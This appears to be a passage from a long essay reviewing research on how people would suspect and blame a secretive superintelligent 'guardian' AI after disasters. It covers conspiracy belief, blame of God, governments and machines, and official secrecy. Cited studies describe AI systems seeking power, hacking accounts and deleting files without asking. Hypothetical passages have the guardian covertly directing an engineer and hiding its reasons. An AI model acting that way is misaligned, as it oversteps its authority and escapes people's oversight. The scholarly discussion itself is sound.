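The correlations do not show whether people have a bias towards seeing agents. Maij, van Schie and van Elk tested this directly in six experiments with 233 people in total. They frightened participants with threatening pictures, classical horror music or a dark basement in virtual reality. The participants then said whether a person was hidden in visual or auditory noise, or whether moving shapes were acting on purpose. Fear did not increase false alarms. In every experiment that involved detecting a person, participants generally leaned towards answering that nobody was there. Their scores were unrelated to their belief in the supernatural.

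This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it. The scares were mild, as Maij and colleagues acknowledge, and participants in a virtual basement were in no real danger. The theory predicts a bias toward seeing agents when missing one is much worse than a false alarm, but in a laboratory the two errors are about equally bad.

In *Belief as explanation*, Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) argue for abandoning the theory because almost 30 years of research have produced no evidence for it. They also think that researchers have misread the 1944 cartoon. Heider and Simmel deliberately made their shapes move like living things, and when later researchers removed some of those cues, people stopped seeing agents. In their view, viewers who describe a jealous triangle have therefore correctly worked out the story the film-makers wanted to tell. If they are right, the cartoon was never a good test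 of seeing agents where there are none, and the weak correlations that Douglas and colleagues found with it are little evidence for or against the theory.

Some studies find that believers in the supernatural detect more agents. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, later work suggests that people detect agents because they already believe in them. This is worse for a guardian than the original theory, because under partial disclosure everyone would start with a true belief in an unseen agent.

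Willard and Russell-Wilks propose instead that people explain events by appealing to minds when the events matter to them and they have no simpler explanation, as with a drought or with why misfortune strikes some people and not others. On this view, the reasoning is slow and takes effort, and people drop it when a better mechanical explanation comes along. They developed the account for gods and spirits, so applying it to a guardian is a guess. If it does apply, a clear engineers' report on the rusted gate should reduce accusations, because it gives the town another explanation. The report would help less with why their dam failed and the one in the next valley held, because engineers may have no answer to that except luck, whereas "the guardian chose us" seems to explain it.

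### Patterns, and the loss of control

Dams would also sometimes fail in clusters by chance. Random events bunch together more than people expect, so three failures in a month can look planned when they are not. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, asked 264 Americans to rate ten strings of ten random coin tosses from completely random to completely determined. People who saw more of a pattern in the tosses believed more in existing conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.37) and in one the researchers had made up about the energy drink Red Bull (0.44). An earlier study, in which people judged the randomness of strings of varying complexity, found no such relationship.

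The fifth study by Van Prooijen and colleagues is closer to the guardian's case. They manipulated people's belief in one conspiracy theory, which changed how much pattern people saw in world events. Seeing more pattern went with more belief in unrelated theories. A guardian's announcement would similarly persuade people that at least one powerful actor is secretly at work, so it might lead them to see plots in elections and epidemics as well as in broken dams.

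A powerful actor takes some control of events away from everybody else, and that loss of control might make people more prone to conspiracy belief. Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, reported six experiments in which people who lacked control saw more images in visual noise, more false correlations in stock market information and more conspiracies. The finding was influential, but later researchers have had trouble replicating it.

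In seven experiments, van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, found that threatening people's sense of control had no effect on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or agency detection. The statistics gave positive evidence for the absence of an effect. In both of Hart and Graether's studies, asking some participants to write about a time when they had no control made no difference to conspiracy belief. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, reported six more online studies that cast doubt on the link between lack of control and conspiracy belief. When Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, pooled the published and unpublished experiments, the average effect was one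 twentieth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. According to PsyPost's *Study suggests conspiracy theory beliefs are not used to compensate*, the effect was slightly larger for specific theories than for general belief in conspiracies.

The results may be mixed because losing control isn't always unpleasant. *Lacking Control* (2011) reports two experiments in which people who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more illusory patterns, but people who lacked it in good circumstances saw fewer images than those in full control. If this holds up, a guardian could take control away during good years without making people more suspicious, but suspicion would grow when things went wrong.

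The largest recent review gives the original idea slightly more support. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to believe*, combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants. Conspiracy beliefs correlated at 0.16 with what they call existential motives, a broad group that covers anxiety and perceived threats as well as low control. That correlation corresponds to less than 3 per cent of the variation. Across all the motives studied, the relationships were weaker in experiments than in surveys, but still significant.

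Real disasters may affect conspiracy belief more than writing exercises do. In *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (2022), Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt followed up their own doubts with studies outside the laboratory. Belief in conspiracies rose among people on the losing side of a political referendum, and belief in weather conspiracies rose among tornado victims. The victims whose sense of control changed most also tended to change their beliefs about the weather most. People whose town had just flooded would probably also become more suspicious about floods. But spending a few minutes remembering helplessness seems to have very little effect on conspiracy belief, so merely knowing that a guardian is in charge may not have much effect either.

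### Suspects who are known to exist

Most of these experiments concern agents that may not exist, such as spirits, thinking mountains or a secret team that demolished the Twin Towers. People in the flooded town know that the guardian exists and are unsure only how far its influence reaches. Two other lines of research are closer to their situation because the suspects are real, or at least real within the story.

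In *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010), Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild reported four studies on why people exaggerate the influence of their enemies. Drawing on the anthropologist Ernest Becker, they proposed that one strong enemy is less frightening than a world full of random dangers, because people can study an enemy and perhaps defeat it. In the first study, they reminded participants of outside hazards. Those who generally felt little control over their lives then attributed more influence to a personal enemy, but those who felt in control did not.

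Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes another of the studies, which took place during the 2008 US presidential campaign. Half of a group of Kansas students considered how much control they had over things like disease and their job prospects. The other half considered trivial matters, such as how much television they watched. The first half then believed more strongly that their candidate's opponents were tampering with voting machines.

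The third study varied how orderly the government seemed. Some students read that the authorities could handle the recession and that better policing was reducing crime. Others read that the government could not handle the recession and that crime was rising despite its efforts. They then judged whether a friend, an enemy or chance was the most likely cause of various events in their lives. Those who had read about the incompetent government blamed enemies more for the bad events. When the system looked orderly, people whose sense of control was threatened were more likely to put more faith in the government than to see an enemy as more powerful. In the fourth study, thinking about an enemy of uncertain power made people whose sense of control had been threatened feel more in control and see outside dangers as smaller.

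How this applies to a guardian depends on whether people see it as the government in the essay or as the enemy. A guardian that visibly kept order should leave people with less need for enemies. Under partial disclosure, though, much of its competence would be invisible, because nobody can see the dams that it quietly saved. What people would see is an actor of uncertain power and a flooded town. This is a reason for the guardian to publish at least its yearly totals, although the studies involved small personal misfortunes and a human government. They also rely on brief threats to control, which have done badly in later experiments on conspiracy belief, so I would not put much weight on them. <!-- -->

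*Is Belief in Conspiracy Theories Pathological?* (Radnitz and Underwood, 2015) came closer still to partial disclosure. About 1,750 Americans read a mock news article about a mysterious deadly illness in a small Midwestern town. The dead had all worked for the town's largest employer, a biochemical company in some versions and a government laboratory in others. A spokesman offered condolences, said an internal investigation was under way and refused to answer questions. Readers then rated how likely it was that the employer was connected to the illness, had done something wrong and was hiding something.

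Besides the type of employer, Radnitz and Underwood varied the number and identifiability of the victims, and whether people first read and wrote about a gloomy economic forecast. The description of the victims made the most difference, changing suspicion by about 0.3 standard deviations. The gloomy forecast raised suspicion by about 0.2, although it had nothing to do with the illness. People suspected the company slightly more than the government laboratory, by about 0.1. Political ideology predicted how much people suspected the company, but almost not at all how much they suspected the laboratory. The effects of the three changes did not noticeably strengthen or weaken one another.

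The overall level of suspicion matters more here than these small differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.98 for the employer being connected with the illness, 3.63 for it hiding something and 3.50 for wrongdoing. Ordinary readers were fairly suspicious of a known, secretive employer after one short article. Much of this suspicion was reasonable, since all the victims worked there, and a guardian will seldom have such an obvious link to a disaster. The experiment can't show how much of the suspicion came from the spokesman's silence, because he refused to answer in every version.

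Once the guardian's existence is public, it hardly matters whether people are too quick to sense an agent, as Barrett's theory claims, so even if the theory were completely wrong, that would be little reassurance about conspiracy belief. The finding that belief in an agent comes before detecting it is more relevant, as is the idea that people attribute events to a mind when they lack another explanation, because both apply to an agent people already believe in.

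The personality findings would probably apply only partly in a guardian's world. Hart and Graether's conspiracy scale, which includes the statement that small, unknown groups hold more power than heads of state, would have the same problem there as the five-item questionnaire. Suspicious people might still accuse the guardian first and most firmly, but calmer people would often join them, so suspicion of the guardian would no longer be much evidence of a person's character.

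## Experiments and surveys on blaming a very powerful agent

People may suspect the guardian of wrecking a dam without blaming it, because blame also requires judging that it did wrong or should have done more. Researchers have studied how people blame God, governments and existing AI systems, which all resemble the guardian in some ways.

### The flooded picnic

In *Blaming God for Our Pain*, the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2010) argue that people understand harm as something one mind does to another. When they see somebody suffer, they look for whoever is responsible. Usually they find a person, which is useful because punishing thieves and bullies reduces their number. Cancer and tsunamis have victims but no human culprit, and Gray and Wegner think people blame God for them instead.

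Gray and Wegner tested this with a story very close to the flooded town's, in which a family is picnicking in a valley when the water suddenly rises. In some versions, a malicious dam worker upstream had raised the water, while others mentioned no such person. In each case, either the whole family drowned or they lost only their lunch. The 139 participants attributed more agency to God only when the family died and there was no dam worker to blame.

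The interaction test for this pattern, which checks whether the effect of the deaths depends on the dam worker's absence, gave F(1,136) = 6.94. If there were no real interaction, a result this large would turn up by chance about once in a hundred experiments. The interaction accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, leaving aside the separate effects of the deaths and the dam worker. This is a modest effect from one small experiment with about 35 people per version. Scientific American's *God's in Mississippi, where the gettin' is good* retells the story with the question of whether God caused the family to drown. The study's measure was milder, since people can think God had a hand in something without accusing him of killing anyone.

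If the theory is right, the town will most readily blame the guardian when people have died and no person is clearly at fault. A corrupt inspector would draw attention away from the guardian. Officials who want to protect the guardian's reputation would therefore have an incentive to convict an engineer, whether or not she was guilty, because a conviction would calm the town.

It is less clear how people would respond if a rusty gate had caused the water to rise. Gray and Wegner's theory suggests that this explanation would not satisfy them, since nobody can hold rust responsible. Willard and Russell-Wilks think people drop explanations in terms of minds when they get a better mechanical one, so they would expect the rust explanation to help satisfy people. The picnic experiment can't settle this, because participants who read about no dam worker had no other explanation for the rising water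 either. It would be easy to rerun the experiment with a version in which the gate rusted through.

Having the dam worker to blame might also reduce people's blame of God more than their blame of the guardian. Once participants had a murderer, they may have stopped thinking about God, but the townspeople would know that a guardian with worldwide surveillance might have seen the man walk up to the controls.

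Gray and Wegner also compared American states. They used 2008 health data, including infant mortality, cancer deaths, infectious disease and violent crime, to build an index of suffering. The index correlated at 0.69 with the share of each state's population that believed in God, and the correlation remained when they controlled for income and education. Mississippi, Alabama and South Carolina scored high on both measures.

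This shows very little about blame. A correlation between state averages doesn't show that the people who suffer are the ones who believe, and averages usually correlate more strongly than individuals do, because averaging removes most of the differences between people. The Southern states also share a religious history much older than the 2008 figures. And the comparison measured only whether people believed in God, so believers who thanked him for recoveries would have counted in favour of the theory as much as those who blamed him.

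### A mind that acts but does not feel

Part of the theory rests on an earlier survey, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which about 2,400 people compared pairs of characters, among them a baby, a dog, a dead woman, a robot and God. They judged which of the two was more capable of things like feeling pain, planning or self-control. Their answers fell along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). Respondents saw adults as having plenty of both, babies as having mostly experience, and God as having a great deal of agency but hardly any experience.

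When researchers later asked about Google, before chatbots were common, people rated it much as they rated God, as pure agency. According to the research that *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews, people now credit AI systems with moderate agency and little experience. People would presumably rate a guardian higher on agency, since everybody would know that it can plan better than they can, and they might rate it about the same as God.

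Agency matters because people hold agents responsible, whereas they feel protective towards things that can suffer. In one study from the same review, people placed artificial intelligence further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees and murderers. So sympathy would do little to stop people from accusing the guardian. Someone who wrongly accuses an engineer may feel guilty when she loses her job, but probably few people would feel guilty about being unfair to a superintelligence.

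### Why believers seldom blame God

Most believers are not angry with God, though we would expect them to be fairly angry if harm makes people look for a mind behind it and God is the most powerful mind they know of. *Few Americans Blame God or Say Faith Has Been Shaken Amid Pandemic* (Nortey, Lipka and Alvarado, 2021) reports a Pew Research Center survey of a nationally representative sample of 6,485 American adults in the second year of Covid. The percentages below are shares of all adults, including the 9 per cent who believed in no higher power and were not asked the questions about God.

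| View | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| "Sometimes bad things just happen" explains suffering very or somewhat well | 86% |
| Most suffering comes from people's actions, not from God | 80% |
| God chooses not to stop suffering because it is part of a larger plan | 50% |
| Satan is responsible for most of the suffering in the world | 44% |
| Often or sometimes angry with God for allowing so much suffering | 17% |
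| All or most suffering is a punishment from God | 4% |

Pew's survey is strong evidence against the idea that people automatically blame whoever is most powerful. Half the country thinks that God could stop suffering and chooses not to, yet only about one in six is angry about it more than rarely. This doesn't refute Gray and Wegner, because Pew asked about suffering in general, much of which has human culprits, while the picnic experiment concerned a death that had none.

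In Harvard Gazette's *In a country shadowed by death, God gets a pass. Why?*, David Lamberth, a philosopher at Harvard Divinity School who helped design the survey, mentions the familiar appeals to human freedom and God's hidden reasons. But he thinks the problem of evil doesn't occur to most believers in a broad way. They go to God for comfort and to their congregations for help.

A guardian could make the same two appeals, but people would be much less likely to go to it for comfort. Nobody grew up singing hymns to it or used its words at a parent's funeral, and no congregation brings food in its name after a flood.

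Pew's survey included people who believe in God or a higher power but belong to no religion, so it gives some idea of how much a religious tradition matters. Its percentages imply that about 32 per cent of these unaffiliated believers say that suffering sometimes makes them doubt that God is entirely loving, compared with 13 per cent of Christians. About 40 per cent of them accept that suffering is part of a larger plan, compared with 63 per cent of Christians. They are also somewhat more often angry with God (23 per cent against 16). Even so, 84 per cent of them attribute most suffering to people, close to the 90 per cent of Christians who do. Some of the difference between the groups must come from people leaving their churches because they had doubts, so it probably overstates the effect of tradition.

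There are two further reasons to expect people to blame the guardian more than they blame God. First, believers who can't forgive God may stop believing in him, and survey questions about anger at God then no longer count them. The guardian's existence would be a public fact, so even its angriest critics would go on believing in it. Second, over two-fifths of Americans can hold Satan responsible, as well as God, for the worst things that happen. People would have no such alternative to the guardian unless a hostile state or another AI filled that role.

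### Voters, sharks and droughts

Governments are in some ways a better comparison than God. They certainly exist, people expect them to prevent disasters, and few citizens worship them. Voters can also punish them in elections, which produces data on blame.

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish governments for bad luck. Their most famous example comes from July 1916, when sharks killed four people on and near the New Jersey shore. President Woodrow Wilson could not have prevented the attacks, but in November his share of the vote in the beach counties was about three percentage points lower than his 1912 result would have predicted. They found a similar pattern with the weather, and estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too wet or too dry.

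They think voters blame the government for a misfortune only when they have a story, plausible in their own culture, about how the government caused it or failed to relieve it. A guardian would make such stories available for almost any misfortune, including shark attacks.

In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) compared every fatal shark attack in American history with county results for the presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The effect that Achen and Bartels had found in New Jersey became smaller and less certain when Fowler and Hall made other reasonable choices about how to analyse the counties. The larger drop that Achen and Bartels had found in two beach towns shrank once Fowler and Hall corrected for changes in the towns' borders. Fowler and Hall also ran the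 same analysis on states and years without shark attacks, and it produced apparent effects often enough that the original one could well have been chance.

Achen and Bartels replied that an isolated attack which nobody connects with politics is not a fair test of their theory, whereas the attacks of 1916 ruined a resort season and caused a national panic. That defence is reasonable, but the shark evidence still comes from one summer in one state, and Fowler and Hall seem to have the stronger argument about it. The weather findings don't depend on the shark evidence.

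Other work on disasters suggests that voters pay attention to what officials do. In *Make It Rain?*, John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that American voters punished presidents and governors somewhat for severe weather damage, but that how officials responded mattered much more. When a governor asked for federal help and the president refused, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. In the terms used here, this is blame for permitting, which looks fairly sensible.

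In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though each dollar of preparation saved an estimated fifteen dollars of later damage. This result should worry a guardian's designers most, because most of what a guardian does is prevention. It would get little credit for the disasters it prevented and would still face questions about any it didn't.

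Voters who are angry with a president can vote for somebody else, but the town cannot remove the guardian, so residents might direct their anger at the politicians who supported it.

### The comfort of somebody in charge

Some psychologists think people also have a motive to defend a powerful agent. In *God and the Government*, Aaron Kay and colleagues (2008) proposed that the world frightens people less if somebody is in control of it, so people who feel they lack control themselves put more faith in an outside power that has it. In one experiment, participants recalled either a good event they had brought about or one they had not. Those who recalled an event they had not brought about believed more strongly in a God who controls events. In another experiment, lowering people's sense of control made them defend their political system more. In survey data from 67 countries, people who felt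 less control over their lives gave more support to government control.

If this effect were strong, a frightened public would have a reason to think well of the guardian, and a disaster might even make people more loyal to it. Later studies by Kay and others suggested that God and government can substitute for each other, since people believed more in a controlling God when their government seemed unstable. A guardian might then take over some of the faith that people now put in both.

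The experimental result did not replicate when Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States (*Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, 2018). Threatening people's sense of control did not increase their belief in a controlling God in either country, and the statistics gave moderate to strong evidence of no effect. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in such a God, but Dutch participants who felt this way did not.

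Feeling powerless may be linked over the long term to trusting a higher power, at least where religion is strong, but a brief reminder of powerlessness doesn't seem to produce that trust. The findings on lost control and conspiracy belief are much the same. A guardian therefore shouldn't count on people being grateful after each flood.

### Dividing blame between an AI and the people around it

Recent experiments have measured how people blame AI systems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short stories in which a person and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. The stories varied in who chose the goal (getting money) and who chose the means (hacking). Participants rated the person and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming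 the other less. About 50 to 90 participants read each version.

| Who did what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human chose goal and means, and the AI hacked | 47 | 87 |
| The human chose the goal, and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose goal and means, and hacked | 73 | 49 |
| The AI chose goal and means, and the human hacked | 57 | 87 |
| The AI chose the goal, and the human chose to hack | 26 | 94 |

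A guardian chooses its own goals and its own means. In the story closest to that, the AI had started seeking power by itself, and people rated its blame at 73. This was no more than they gave an AI that had chosen a criminal way to carry out someone's innocent request. Once the AI made the harmful decision, more independence did not increase its blame. People still rated the user's blame at 49, even though the AI had formed the plan alone.

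The results for human hackers matter if the guardian works through people. A guardian might tell an engineer to keep a spillway gate shut without telling her why. She would then be in the position of the person who hacked on an AI's instructions, whom readers blamed far more than the AI. If she had been asked only to reduce the risk downstream and had chosen the gate herself, the guardian would get very little of the blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports a similar result. People punished selfish behaviour about equally whether an AI or a human had advised it.

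Carro and Lagnado then added the company that had developed the AI to the scenario. In one version the company had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway, and in another it had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer highly responsible for causing the loss in both. Mentioning the developer lowered the ratings for the human user but left those for the AI largely unchanged. If the same happened with the guardian, people who blamed its makers might blame the engineers and the council less, but they would be no less angry with the guardian.

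Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found more of a trade-off. In their first two studies, people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether it was a human or an autonomous machine. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. This suggests that accusations against a guardian would partly replace accusations against the mayor or a minority. Carro and Lagnado's result suggests that this depends on who is added as a suspect, because a new human suspect took blame from another human but hardly any from the machine. Neither team tested the case that matters most here, in which people already have a human suspect and then learn that a powerful AI may have been involved.

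Blame can also move in the opposite direction, from an AI to people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans each acted as a juror in two of four cases. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's files. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check on both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One of them gave the AI 65 per cent for deleting the files without asking anybody, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

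Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user rather than to the company that had deployed it. Some of this is arithmetic, since the remaining shares have to grow when one party is removed. But in 26 of 95 judgments, the victim or the user gained more than that would explain. One juror first gave the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the same juror gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45.

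Everyone in the study got the same instruction, so no comparison group rated the cases twice without it, and some of the changes may have been second thoughts. The finding is still worrying because no court is likely to be able to try a guardian. If an inquiry into the dam had to leave the guardian out, people might shift its share of the blame onto the engineers, or onto families who had bought houses below a dam that everyone knew was old. The people hurt by this spillover would include the guardian's own victims, if it had any.

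The fault that jurors assigned to the AI correlated only weakly with how much planning and self-control (0.12) or feeling (0.11) they saw in the AI systems they use, and both correlations could easily be due to chance. This fits poorly with the idea that people put more blame on things they see as having more agency, although the jurors were rating their own everyday software and not the system in the story.

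Blame for one AI may also spread to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people saw a chatbot as more of a wrongdoer after it acted immorally, and the increase was larger than for a human assistant who did the same thing. According to the paper's subtitle, people judge all AIs for the actions of one. If the town blamed the guardian for a flood, people could therefore come to distrust the program that reads their X-rays.

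*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), however, notes that people often don't treat troubling AI behaviour as a moral violation. It separates moral badness from functional badness, as when a machine doesn't work properly. Someone whose chatbot gives a wrong answer may just think that it is broken. If something went wrong under a guardian, though, a malfunction might be the last explanation to occur to people, because the announcement would have told them that the guardian was cleverer than they are.

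Participants in all these experiments were told exactly what the AI had done, so the results show how people assign blame when they know the facts. That situation is closest to open rule. Under partial disclosure, townspeople would first have to guess the facts, and the size of their mistakes would depend as much on that guess as on how they assigned blame.

### Blame for doing nothing

People usually judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to act that causes the same harm. That would help a guardian, since most accusations against it would concern harm it had allowed. But people seem to apply a different standard to robots.

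Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, reported three studies of a dilemma in which four people will die unless someone sacrifices one person to save them. People blamed a human more for sacrificing the one person than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, ran two more experiments and found a similar pattern of judgments in the United States and Japan.

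It also appears when the robot only gives advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people rated how much they blamed an adviser who had recommended acting or not acting in a moral dilemma. A human adviser got nearly the same blame either way, 3.30 for recommending action and 3.39 for recommending inaction. A robot got 4.16 for action and 5.26 for inaction. The evidence that people blamed the robot more than the human was very strong when the advice was not to act, but inconclusive when the advice was to act. The comparison between the robot's two scores was also inconclusive.

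One explanation is that people expect machines to be good at calculating how many lives are at stake. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes over 80 randomised experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If that applied to a guardian, its good intentions would be a weak defence, because the town would judge it mainly by the number of dead.

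Not every study has found this. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), people blamed a robot less when its decision led to harm than when it didn't, which is the reverse of how they usually judge humans and hard to explain on any theory. What the robot had known affected blame much more than the outcome did. Descriptions of an agent's state of mind also seem to matter in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, which reports seven experiments with short stories. When the researchers removed wording about what the agents thought and clarified the question about responsibility, people saw good results as more intentional than bad ones, for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that people default to a charitable reading when nothing in the story points to a guilty mind.

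That gives partial disclosure an unexpected advantage. People who don't know what the guardian knew might give it the benefit of the doubt, but they wouldn't if a record showed that it had noticed the crack in March. However, the robots in these stories were ordinary machines that could plausibly have missed something. Many people would assume that a guardian with cameras everywhere knew about the crack.

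A guardian that acted on every chance to save lives would still have to choose whom to save. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people, in which a robot could rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or two people who were to blame for it. People judged the robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent victim. A guardian that always saved the larger number would sometimes pull two drunk drivers from a river and let the woman they had hit drown. Her family could read about that choice under open rule, but might never learn of it under partial disclosure.

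## Experiments on secrecy, partial disclosure and correction

Readers in the blame experiments knew exactly what the AI had done, whereas the people of the flooded town would know only what the authorities chose to release. Researchers have tested how people respond when officials release all, some or none of the information, though the officials in these experiments are human and have nothing like a guardian's powers.

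### Black boxes with nothing behind them

The experiment closest to partial disclosure concerns TWA Flight 800, which exploded soon after leaving New York on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited. Some people believe instead that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and that the government has covered it up.

In *Classified or Coverup?* (2016), Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues asked 2,524 Americans to read a short, balanced article that gave both the official account of a plane crash and the claim that the government had covered up the cause. A third then read three government documents supporting the official account: a transcript of radio traffic at the time of the crash, a summary of the radar evidence, and the investigators' conclusion. Another third read the same documents with black boxes added to make it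 look as if officials had censored them. The boxes covered only blank space, so both groups read the same words. The remaining participants read recipes from a 1930s cookbook. Everyone then rated five statements, including one that the government was covering up the true cause. Scores ran from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning stronger conspiracy belief.

Nyhan and colleagues repeated the study with 2,515 new participants. The only change was a note before the censored documents, in which the government said it had to black out details of airline procedures and military operations to protect aviation safety and national security.

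| What participants read | Mean belief, study 1 | Above the midpoint, study 1 | Mean belief, study 2 | Above the midpoint, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |
| Complete documents | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |

In both studies, people who saw black boxes believed in the conspiracy more than people who saw the complete documents. The difference was small, about 0.15 standard deviations in the first study, but only the boxes can explain it. Nyhan and colleagues think readers reasoned that a government that blacks something out must have something to hide, which is a fair inference for anyone who can't see what was blacked out.

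The censored documents may still have lowered belief somewhat. In the second study, they lowered it by about half as much as the complete documents did (0.14 points compared with 0.29). In the first, they lowered it by 0.08 points, which could easily be due to chance, while the complete documents lowered it by 0.28. The half-withheld record in the factory example also lowered suspicion less than a full one.

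There is only weak evidence that the government's note caused the better result in the second study. The gap between censored and complete documents was 0.20 points without the note and 0.15 with it, a difference that could easily arise between two separate samples. The note didn't remove the effect of the boxes, and it came from the same government that readers were wondering whether to suspect.

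Nyhan and colleagues expected the boxes to most affect people who already tended to see conspiracies, but neither study showed this. In the first, the boxes clearly raised belief among the less suspicious participants, while the more suspicious ones believed more in the conspiracy whatever they read. A guardian's refusals to comment might likewise most affect people who would otherwise have given it the benefit of the doubt.

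These results count against the claim that releasing part of the truth provokes more suspicion than releasing nothing, which is one version of the view that partial disclosure is the worst arrangement. Censored documents did no worse than no documents in the first study and somewhat better in the second. An authority that people already suspect seems to lose nothing by publishing what it can.

However, the results don't show that partial disclosure is better than full concealment, because no group was under full concealment. All three groups knew whom to suspect, and the experiment varied only how much that suspect released. Even the people who read recipes had just read about the crash, the missile theory and the official denial, so they were like townspeople whose guardian has refused to comment. Testing full concealment would have required participants who had never heard of the US Navy.

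The evidence favours open rule over partial disclosure, but only by a fifth of a point or less on a six-point scale. About three-quarters of the people who read censored documents didn't lean towards the conspiracy. If secrecy made people blame a known power for everything, that share should have been much lower.

A guardian would probably do worse than the government did here. Nyhan and colleagues expect real censorship, which removes words that matter, and news reports that dwell on the censorship to have larger effects than their empty boxes. Their readers also had no special reason to think that somebody had forged the radar data. If a superintelligence could have tampered with a dam's control log, people reading it would have such a reason, and even a complete log might reassure them very little.

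### An accusation before and during a scandal

A guardian that kept its operations secret for years would probably have one or two exposed. Exposing one operation could make people more suspicious of unrelated events. *Cynicism, Conspiracies, and Contemporaneous Conditions Moderating Experimental Treatment Effects* (Einstein and Glick, 2015) reports an experiment that gives some idea of how much.

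In the autumn of 2012, Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, accused the US Bureau of Labor Statistics of manipulating unemployment figures for political reasons. In January 2013, a quiet month in politics, Einstein and Glick showed people a news article containing his accusation and a rebuttal, then asked whether the bureau calculated its figures as accurately as possible or manipulated them. They repeated the experiment in May, when the Obama administration was in trouble over the killing of Americans in Benghazi, its seizure of journalists' phone records, and the tax authority's treatment of conservative groups. None of this concerned unemployment figures, but the share of readers who thought the figures were manipulated was about 30 per cent in January (of 221 people) and nearly 50 per cent in May (of 102).

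In January, people who read the article with Welch's accusation were less likely to think the figures were manipulated than those who read the same economic news without it. Einstein and Glick's explanation is that a specific accusation made people consider how plausible it was. The effect disappeared in May. Officials who want to clear a guardian of suspicion might therefore do better to state the accusation and answer it than to ignore it, as long as they do so in quiet times.

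The scandals may also have lowered confidence in institutions that had no part in them. Among people who read no article, confidence in the presidency and Congress was lower in May, and so was confidence in the food and drug regulator, the census bureau, local schools and local police. The drops were modest, and some were not statistically significant.

Einstein and Glick couldn't assign people to months at random, so something other than the scandals may have changed between January and May. Chance is a less likely explanation, because two separate January samples gave almost the same level of belief. The question also had no suitable answer for people who thought the bureau was merely careless, which probably inflated suspicion in both months.

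Later reporting suggested that the press had exaggerated the tax scandal. If that scandal contributed to the rise in suspicion, a guardian could lose the public's trust over an operation that was harmless or looked much worse than it was. Ruling openly would not necessarily protect the guardian, because a public record of every dam it had decided not to save would regularly give newspapers new scandals to report.

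### When people approve of secrecy

People sometimes take secrecy as a sign of quality rather than a reason for suspicion. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) reported three experiments showing this among Americans in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In the first, people recommending which foreign politicians to support gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In the second, described in the New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, participants read two real government papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They thought more highly of a paper when it was labeled secret. In the third, participants thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions rested on secret information.

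A guardian might benefit from this. If it let a dam fail and said it had acted on information it could not share, some people would assume the information was very good. But the same habit could help the guardian's accusers. A leaked file marked "secret" that described how the guardian jammed the gate would probably convince more people than the same words in a newspaper column, even if somebody had forged the file.

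In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), Myrick tested whether people object to secret operations as such. She gave three samples of about 1,000 American adults short stories about a foreign crisis, such as a rebellion against a dictator who tortured his people. In each story, the US government intervened and either told the American public or kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, learned whether the operation had worked, and rated their approval again.

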